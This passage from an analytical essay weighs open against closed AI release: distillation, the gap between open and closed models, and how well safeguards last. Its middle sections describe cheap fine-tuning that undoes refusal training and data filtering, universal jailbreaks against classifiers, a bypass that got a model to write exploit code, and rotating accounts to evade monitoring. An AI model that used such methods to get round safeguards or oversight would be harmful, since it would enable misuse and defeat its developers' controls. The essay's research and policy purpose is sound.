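The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Their advisory is good reason to believe that large-scale distillation took place, but it does not establish how much of K3's ability came from it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about the Chinese industry as a whole. Only Moonshot could measure distillation's contribution to K3, because that would require retraining the model without the disputed data and comparing the two versions.

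K3's poor results at hacking may show a limit of distillation. The British and American government testing bodies tested K3 on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible because distillation trains a model on another model's answers, and Fable's safeguards block many questions about hacking.

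GLM-5.3 is evidence against that explanation. A month after K3's launch, GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview at building such exploits. Its developer, Z.ai, is also among the accused, but Z.ai can hardly have copied those skills from Mythos Preview, which only approved organisations could use. Either Z.ai found another source or it developed much of the ability itself. If it developed much of the ability itself, restricting access to a model will not hold back a capable rival for long.

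### The gap between closed and open models

The usual way to measure the delay is to take an open-weight model's score and find how long ago the best closed model had the same score. Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

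Part of the 93 days comes from when the gap was measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. For earlier models, Raschka also gives the lag on the day of release, which was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Epoch AI estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by averaging the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, using a score that combines many benchmarks. The average gap was four months. It rose to six months when the open model's score had to be strictly higher instead of statistically similar.

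Others have tested particular abilities or used questions that developers could not have seen. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's score. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

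| Who measured it | Open models | What they measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best on each day | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading open models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including mathematics and software | About 8 months |
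| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The shorter estimates are probably too low. Developers of open models may tune them to do well on public tests, and the online analysis *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers of closed models also have unreleased models, which none of these comparisons include. On the other hand, AISI did not try to maximize the performance of the open models it tested, so an attacker might do somewhat better with them.

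It is harder to say whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its newer figure suggests that open models were catching up at hacking. Epoch AI's general measure of the gap rose, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line to the day when the gap would reach zero. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin had also averaged 18 benchmarks and found the gap steady at just under five months, which proved a better guide than the trend line. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparisons over several years are difficult because no single set of tests suits both old and new models.

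The gap between closed and open models is a reasonable measure of what closed developers gain by withholding weights, since it would be zero if they published the weights at launch. It is much shorter than the two years or more that GPT-3's imitators needed, even though leading models now cost far more to train. Several wealthy companies now publish weights, and they already know that large language models are worth building.

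### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare. Suppose an open model will match a closed one after four months, and defenders need one month to fix the flaws that the closed model can find. If defenders get access to the closed model at once, they finish three months early. If they have to wait three and a half months for access, attackers get the open model before the fixes are done. If the fixes take a year, as they might for old equipment in hospitals or power stations, even immediate access leaves defenders exposed for eight months.

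A delay therefore helps most when people maintain software that updates quickly and have early access to the model. It does little for organisations without early access, or when a defence takes years to develop, as with a new virus. An average gap may also mislead defenders about the particular ability they fear. K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general measure, but it produced no complete exploits in a test where the leading models often succeeded.

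Withholding a model delays attackers without much money the most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI of a year earlier or less. Someone with only a gaming computer may have to wait longer than someone who can rent larger machines. But renting is cheap. In AISI's tests, one long attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Once the delay is over, criminals can use the same ability at a lower price and without a company watching their requests.

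Withholding a model delays governments with their own AI laboratories much less, because they can train a model themselves or try to steal the weights. To slow these governments, a developer may do better by securing its computers and keeping its methods secret than by vetting its customers.

The gap also reopens as closed models improve. By the time GLM-5.3 offered abilities like those of Mythos Preview, Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models. As long as closed models stay a few months ahead, defenders can get a head start on each new ability. Developers could lengthen that head start by giving defenders access while a model is still in testing, since all these estimates measure the delay from when a closed model becomes publicly available.

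## Whether safeguards survive on released models and behind interfaces

When an open model catches up with a closed one, criminals get the same abilities unless the open model's developer has built in safeguards that last. The developer of a downloadable model can put safeguards only in the weights or the licence, because it can't control how people run their copies. A developer that offers an API can also filter requests and answers, monitor use and decide who may have an account.

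Developers of biology models have built safeguards into both interfaces and released models. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the AlphaFold 3 web server does not allow predictions for certain viral proteins. Evo and ESM3-open are available for download, so their developers removed viruses from the training data.

### Refusal training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training on enormous amounts of text. Developers then train it on far fewer examples to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. This changes the model's behaviour but removes little of its knowledge, so someone with the weights can bring the knowledge back with a little more training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at a few hundred steps, at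 negligible cost. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a small batch of examples.

Researchers have tried to design weights that resist such retraining. Besides MimosaNet, Shevlane describes replacing a model with a smaller, simpler one trained to imitate it. The replacement hides the original's structure and is harder to fine-tune. Another method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred training steps.

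Users can also remove a safeguard without meaning to. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, tried to build language models that had never learned biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all of their data and others on a version filtered to remove that material. To measure the results safely, they used a public test of related but harmless knowledge.

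Their filter first searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these words to need a closer look. A small classifier then checked the others and removed those it classified as dangerous. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining data. This must have thrown out a lot of harmless science, but the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge.

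The team had to fix the biology test before using it to measure whether the filter worked, because a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest of the four answers. The team removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also used a harder format in which a model could not compare the answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

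The team then trained the filtered models on the kind of text it had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood. Training on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either.

This is a big improvement over earlier methods, but it is still cheap to defeat. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the protection would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect the data to be a larger obstacle, because the makers of the test spent over $200,000 on their questions and documents, and actually dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore protects best when the missing knowledge is scarce, because an attacker only has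 to collect material that is already public.

Filtered models can also use information they are given, and they answered well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. The team points out that a person who can find such a document could also read it without the model. That is less reassuring for a very capable model, which might explain a paper that a novice could not follow.

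Filtering training data seems to keep models from learning facts, but not habits such as abusiveness. When other researchers removed toxic text from their training data, the resulting models were not reliably harder to turn abusive. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise knowledge to help with a weapon but very little to insult someone. If they are right, filtering would do little against propaganda. Hacking would be a difficult case too, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same knowledge as finding one to repair.

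The experiment used small models that had not been trained as chatbots. Later work has also questioned how much the filtering achieved. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the filtered models' advantage could disappear in short training runs, and proved that missing information alone cannot guarantee slow relearning. Their runs lasted fewer than 300 steps, so they did not repeat the original experiment's longest test.

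Other researchers are trying to make relearning slower. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining instead of only filtering it out. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining text as it did after filtering alone. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of a single hostile training run on the *Deep Ignorance* models at about $50. If the same factor of 20 applied there, the run would cost about $1,000, which might discourage a curious amateur but not a criminal group.

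### Evo 2 and other biology models

The model Evo 2 predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts words. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and published the weights, code and data (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from the training data so that the model would not help anyone design a human virus.

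The developers' own checks suggested that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was bad at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses, and its estimates of how mutations affect their proteins were unrelated to laboratory measurements. When the team tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random. But Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might get around the exclusion.

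Later tests confirmed the warning. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, partly restored the missing abilities with further training. On one task, recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, the retrained model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, report that some of the excluded knowledge was easy to recover and some had remained in the model all along. They also found the model's abilities too modest and unreliable for easy misuse. Its predictions of the effects of mutations correlated only weakly with the measured effects, at about 0.2.

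Black and colleagues could not say how well Evo 2 would have done without the exclusion, because nobody had trained an unfiltered version. Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained protein models in pairs, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering did more to reduce the larger models' abilities on viral proteins, and left their other abilities almost unchanged. Reversing the filtering also cost more as the models grew, but even the largest needed less than $80 of computing. By a common rule of thumb, that is under 0.5% of the computing used to train the model.

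The cost might become a serious obstacle for much bigger models, but Maiwald and colleagues do not rely on this. They suggest that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the dangerous data. As a precaution, they published their own results but not the weights, the filtered data or the code for retraining.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly argues that filtering is likely to slow or deter people who want to misuse a biology model, but not stop them. It also warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from biology models. An attacker's lack of skill is therefore becoming less of a protection.

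### Responsible-use licences

A developer who owns the rights to a model can also forbid harmful uses in its licence and sue anyone who breaks the terms. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) turned a principle from the Montréal Declaration into a clause against spreading lies or propaganda. For a program that describes pictures, they suggested banning its use to identify things for people with impaired vision, because a wrong description could endanger them. Their sample licence also requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same restrictions.

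The wording for early language models was much looser. OpenAI added a note to GPT-2's licence asking people to "use GPT-2 responsibly" and to label what they made with it. Salesforce's non-binding request for CTRL was longer, and covered environmental destruction and human rights abuses as well as violence and hate. Even a binding condition can be too vague to enforce. The licence for JSON, a common format for storing data, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", a condition most users can persuade themselves they meet.

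Even with a precisely worded licence, the owner still has to discover a violation, identify the user and go to court. Violations are hard to discover when someone runs a model privately, and a volunteer developer can hardly afford to sue a large corporation. The sample licence lets the owner demand the return or destruction of every copy, but the owner could not check that nobody had kept one.

Licences work better on companies that want to stay within the law. Their lawyers read a piece of software's terms before staff use it, and may reject the software to avoid a lawsuit. A restriction on facial recognition might therefore keep a respectable firm from selling it to the police, but it would not stop a fraudster who never reads the licence. Contractor and colleagues note that a developer who offers a service through an API can enforce its terms by ending the service, which is easier than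 suing.

### Filters and monitoring behind an API

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can surround it with classifiers that users cannot remove. In February 2025 Anthropic published a test of this approach on an older Claude model, using 10,000 prompts designed to get past the model's refusals. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased the cost of running the model by about a quarter, but led it to refuse only slightly more harmless requests.

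Anthropic then invited the public to break the system. Over several days, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them got past all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on many requests. The filters stopped most attempts but not the most persistent people, which is what O'Brien and colleagues expect of such filters in general.

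AISI has also tested companies' safeguards, and in December 2025 it reported finding universal jailbreaks for every system it had examined. Its experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. The difference is encouraging, but two models are not enough to establish a trend, and companies differ in how much they invest in protection.

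Safeguards on newer models have failed too, including those on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, though Anthropic considered that failure minor. Nobody has published a failure rate for Fable that can be compared with the 2025 figures. The available evidence supports the claim that a good filter makes misuse slower and less reliable, but not that it makes misuse impossible.

Monitoring helps most when an attacker needs several attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of attempts get past a filter, and that each failed attempt has a 20% chance of leading the developer to close the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.2), or about 17%. Without monitoring, the attacker could keep trying until an attempt succeeded.

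Closing an attacker's account helps less if the attacker can easily open new ones. With ten accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 85%. The fraudulent accounts in the distillation dispute suggest this is a realistic concern. Closing an account is more effective when the developer checks customers' identities than when it asks only for an email address.

When a safeguard on a hosted model fails, the developer can also fix it for all users at once, change the rules, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic temporarily did with Fable 5. But the developer has to notice the failure first, which is hard when the output looks as harmless as the GPT-3 blog posts of 2020.

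A hosted service can also make better use of filtered training data than a public release can. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dangerous knowledge, then let only trusted users connect it to a database that supplies the missing facts. The model's ability to use such information is a weakness after a public release, because anyone can supply it. Behind an API, the company could give a vaccine researcher access to the database and deny it to an anonymous customer using the same model.

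### The size of the advantage

Controlling access through an API protects much better against people with little money or skill than building safeguards into a released model. In some cases researchers have studied, one person can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards for less than $100, then post the altered copy for others to use. Someone who finds a way past an API's filters can share the method too, but the developer can block it the next day. An open model's safeguards have to hold on every copy against every future method of attack, and attackers have unlimited time.

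The advantage of keeping a model behind an interface depends on the kind of harm. A criminal who wants to break into hundreds of companies needs a model for weeks, and loses a lot when the developer closes the account. Someone who needs a single set of instructions may get them in one conversation, so the filter has to work the first time. Monitoring is therefore a better defence against long hacking campaigns than against the disclosure of one dangerous piece of biological knowledge.

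How much harm a closed model's filters prevent also depends on what else people can download. Once an open model such as GLM-5.3 nearly matches the closed one, good filters still keep the closed model's developer from helping criminals directly, but they prevent much less harm.

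## Whether companies withhold for safety or for profit, and who gains power

A company that keeps its model behind an API can close a criminal's account and charge other users for access. Keeping the weights private hinders both misuse and competitors, so outsiders who see only the decision can't tell why the company made it. Most companies probably withhold for both safety and profit. A commercial motive doesn't prove that withholding was wrong, because a profitable decision can still protect the public. But the motive helps predict what the company will do when safety and profit conflict.

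### OpenAI's founding promise and GPT-4

When OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory in December 2015, they said that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. But in January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, wrote privately to Elon Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything helped with recruitment for the moment. OpenAI published the email in 2024, when Musk was suing it for abandoning its mission.

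Sutskever was responding to the worry that somebody unscrupulous with a lot of computing power could use published work to build an unsafe system. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, so the email is good evidence that some of its leaders had a sincere safety reason for secrecy from the start. It also shows that they favored openness early on partly because it helped them hire people.

When OpenAI presented GPT-4 in March 2023, it already had a very successful product in ChatGPT. The technical report gave many test scores but left out the model's size, training data, computing used and training method. OpenAI had published much of this for GPT-3. The report gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also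 said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past.

There is a safety case for hiding these details, because imitators of GPT-3 saved time by reusing its published settings. But a list of data sources would also have helped outsiders check whether GPT-4 had seen the test questions in training. OpenAI did not explain which details were dangerous and which were merely useful to competitors.

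### Google DeepMind and the transparency index

Google DeepMind also became more careful about publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the laboratory had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer paper today. That 2017 Google paper introduced the design behind almost all current language models, including those of Google's competitors. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had stopped a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than GPT-4. An embargo on new methods could serve safety or profit, but it is hard to see how stopping an unflattering comparison would prevent misuse.

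The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover topics such as training data, computing, testing and the effects of a model after release. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall came about because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies. Still, Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. IBM scored 95 in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about their data and computing.

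IBM's score shows that a business can disclose far more than most do, although IBM has fewer secrets that leading laboratories would want. The low scores of some open-weight developers are better evidence of motive. Meta, for example, had published the weights of its Llama models, which are much more useful to a criminal than a description of the training data, so fear of misuse cannot explain why it withheld information about the data. Concern about competition and copyright lawsuits is a more likely explanation.

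### Meta's changes of policy

Meta has changed its position on open weights several times. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that giving models away would not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not make its money by selling access to them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence. Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its releases.

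In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. It offered the model in its own app and gave selected users a private preview of an API. The Decoder suggested that the reason was commercial, since Meta's huge spending on computers and staff eventually has to start paying for itself. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said the company planned to open later versions.

Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg warned that if a few people, businesses or governments controlled superintelligence, everyone else would be worse off. He also defended distillation as learning from "anything you can observe" (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). This principle suits a company that is behind its competitors. Fortune (2026) suggested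 that Meta may have returned to openness to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A critic quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026) supported shared access to AI but said that Meta alone would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta.

In September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they are among the most capable, so Meta would gain less from opening a leading model. In October Meta published Muse Spark Open. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company would keep releasing good open models but would not open-source its strongest, according to IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026).

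A cautious company would open everything but its strongest model, but so would a company that wanted to sell its best product and give away the second best. The timing of Meta's Muse Spark Open release also fits both motives. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without Muse Spark Open and another new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta's release therefore probably added little risk, and it also won back users whom Meta was losing.

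### How often companies release their code

The best figures on code come from *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), which sampled 565 NeurIPS papers. About 81% of the all-academic teams released their code. The paper's statistical model predicts about 49% for teams made up only of company researchers, a difference of about 32 percentage points.

The estimate rests on only 94 papers, because the others did not present a new model. Code was released for 69 of them. On average, 27% of a paper's authors worked in industry, so the researchers estimated how the chance of release changes as that share rises, controlling for the year and the number of authors. The result is statistically significant but imprecise. If the academic rate is 81%, the margin of error puts the company rate between about 19% and 80%. Academic and industry researchers both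 became more likely to release code between 2018 and 2021.

These figures don't show why company teams released less, because Besiroglu and colleagues recorded whether code was available but did not ask the teams for their reasons. A company's code may depend on internal software that outsiders can't run, or its lawyers may be slow to approve a release. Its managers may also fear misuse or want to keep an advantage. The sample ends before GPT-4 and covers code, whereas the main dispute today is about model weights.

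The difference still matters because companies now train most large models. University laboratories produced about 65% of the notable models that used the most computing power in the early 2010s, and about 10% in the early 2020s. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 new models with over a billion parameters in 2022. Companies alone built 16 of them, and universities alone built one. The field could therefore become less open even if no company changed its policy.

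Companies also have selfish reasons to publish. Publishing can help them attract staff, impress investors, stop a competitor from patenting the idea, and get outsiders to find bugs for free. A company's decision to publish or withhold therefore doesn't prove whether it is acting for the public good or out of greed.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Many proposals for safer publication rely on companies reviewing their own papers. A dispute at Google in 2020 showed why researchers may distrust such reviews. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, Emily Bender of the University of Washington, and others had written a paper about the dangers of large language models. They discussed the energy used in training, the prejudices models pick up from huge collections of web text, and people's tendency to assume that fluent writing reflects understanding. Google was using such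 models to improve its search engine.

Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed the paper, and set conditions for staying at the company. Google said it accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. He added that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. These are ordinary criticisms, but the conference had its own reviewers to judge the paper's quality, and they accepted it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that internal reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for how well they covered earlier research. Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had added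 a review for sensitive topics and had asked some authors to strike a positive tone.

The public evidence does not prove that Google wanted to suppress criticism, though Le Roux's account makes it more plausible. Google did not claim that the paper would help anyone do harm, but a company that can block a paper for safety can use the same procedure to block one that embarrasses it. Outsiders usually see neither the paper nor the reviewers' reasons. They could judge this case because Bender didn't work for Google, and the paper came out in March 2021. Companies would be easier to trust if they gave authors written reasons and let them appeal to someone outside the company.

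### Whether controlled access centralises power

When a model stays on a company's computers, the company currently makes most of the decisions about who may use it. Shevlane acknowledges the objection that this centralises power. Developers may make bad decisions, especially when they have something to sell, and users may have no way to hold them to account.

He answers that controlled access need not leave the decisions to companies. Governments could forbid developers to offer a model for illegal uses, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Governments or independent bodies could also set standards for who gets access to what. He then gives two reasons to doubt that releasing a model widely would distribute power.

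The first uses Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom and a power. A person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it, but no power over how anybody else uses it. Suppose a town's residents all download a facial recognition model. Each can now identify strangers, but they have no way to decide together that nobody should. Shevlane distinguishes two meanings of "democratising" AI, which are letting many people use the technology and giving them a collective say in how people design and use it. An open release achieves the first and can undermine the second, because nobody can enforce a common rule any longer.

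This is a good argument against calling open release democratic, but a weaker one for controlled access as it exists, since a company's customers don't vote on its rules either. With open weights, a hospital that dislikes a supplier's terms can at least run an open model instead, which limits what the supplier can demand. Shevlane's answer depends on governments or independent bodies taking part in the decisions. Until they do, users of a closed model have no say in its rules and lack the freedom that open weights would give them.

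Shevlane's second reason is that people who already have power may benefit most from a widely available technology. If everyone can buy handcuffs, the police gain the most because the law allows them to make arrests. Similarly, AI monitoring tools are more useful to employers than to employees, who can't insist on monitoring their bosses. Data, money and legal authority all make a model more useful to those who have them.

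How well this argument works depends on who would have the model without a release. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is worth ten points to a large company and two to a small one. If it is released, the large company gains eight points more than the small one. If neither would otherwise have had it, the release increases inequality. But if the large company would have had it anyway, the release narrows the gap from ten points to eight. Controlled access often resembles this last case. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the first to receive it.

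The argument is also stronger for some technologies than for others. Surveillance requires cameras, records and authority over the people being watched, which few individuals have. Hacking requires much less, and people worry about open models such as GLM-5.3 because they could make a small group of criminals more powerful. Anyone who opposes an open release because it would help criminals can't also assume that it would benefit only the powerful.

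Shevlane adds that a developer could deny its model to a government that wanted to use it for repression. This is easiest when the government is foreign, because a developer's own government can retaliate, as the American Department of War did in February 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Scott (2026) criticises both sides in an opinion article, *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. He compares the July letter in favour of open weights with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from the same month that employees of leading AI companies organised and more than 1,300 people signed. It asked the American government to support an international effort to slow the development of the most advanced models. Scott expects the open-weights letter to spread the industry's products through the whole economy, and *Pacing the Frontier* to make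 a few companies indispensable for defining the dangers and writing the rules. He is right that a government will rely on those companies for much of its information, but it would rely on them even more if it did no testing of its own.

### The American order on Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government itself decided who could use a model. On 12 June, Anthropic received the order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, which covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

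The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said the letter cited national security without giving details, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon's researchers had found. In one case, the researchers got the model to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit.

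According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to keep a product from all foreigners everywhere. Some people suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic because of the dispute in February. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that later in June the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This makes it less likely that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic.

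On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also refused more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, share information about attacks, and provide computing power for official tests. The government thus gained more influence over later releases, although Anthropic had already been working with it on testing for almost two years.

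Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with a fair and open procedure. Although it had an obvious interest in objecting to this order, its complaint about secret reasons is sound, because outsiders could not tell whether the government had acted on a real danger, a misunderstanding or a grudge. Critics make the same complaint when AI companies withhold models. Moving the decision from a company to a government makes it more accountable only if the government gives its reasons.

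### The House report on Chinese models

American politicians have also begun to treat open models as a source of foreign power. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had studied how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Chinese open-weight models. They found that American companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

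The chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs believe the models will be harder to remove, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without revealing their origin. They also fear prices will rise once customers depend on the models. They point to licences with terms like Kimi K3's, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

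The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. If China stops publishing new models, a company that has already downloaded one can keep running it on its own computers, though it would miss later improvements. By contrast, a foreign customer of Anthropic lost Fable 5 overnight. The chairs have a stronger point about hidden behaviour. A company may not notice that a developer has trained a model to act differently in some situations, and copies of the model would spread the problem.

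Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairs made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and requiring companies to list the models in their products. The chairs also want the United States to develop its own open-weight models, so they don't object to open weights as such. They want American developers to gain the influence that comes from having others build on their models.

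### How to tell a safety decision from a commercial one

Evidence about whether a company withholds for safety or for profit is useful only if it would look different under the two motives. A company with either motive might refuse to publish weights or mention safety in a statement. The following evidence would better distinguish the two.

| Evidence | What safety would lead a company to do | What profit would lead it to do |
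|---|---|---|
| The rule it applies | Set thresholds in advance and follow them | Decide after seeing what competitors do |
| What it withholds | Only details that would help someone do harm | Harmless details and embarrassing results too |
| What happens when the danger passes | Release the model or paper | Keep it private while it still earns money |
| Who can check | Independent researchers, including critics | Customers and partners |
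| What the decision costs | Accept lost sales | Relax the restriction when it becomes expensive |

OpenAI's handling of its early models illustrates the third test. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full once others had released similar models. When Meta and BigScience shared models comparable to GPT-3 in 2022, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and continued to sell access. Safety may have influenced the original decision to withhold the weights, but by then the commercial reason was much stronger.

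A safety measure is better evidence of sincere concern when it hurts the company's business. Anthropic says that its 30-day record-keeping on Fable "carries real costs for us with customers", and its safeguards annoy people by blocking harmless requests. Both choices count in favour of sincerity. But a company may hope to earn back any money it loses, because a reputation for safety also attracts business customers. The evidence would be stronger if a company kept a restriction after losing a lot of money to a less careful competitor.

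Internal documents could provide more direct evidence of why a company withheld a model, especially if they were written before it had to defend the decision in public. Sutskever's 2016 email is valuable for this reason, and the public saw it only because of a lawsuit. A company could give an outside auditor its risk assessments, its sales forecasts and the minutes of the meeting where it made the decision. The auditor could then report whether the company had identified a specific danger before withholding the model, and whether it had considered a safer form of release that would have earned less.
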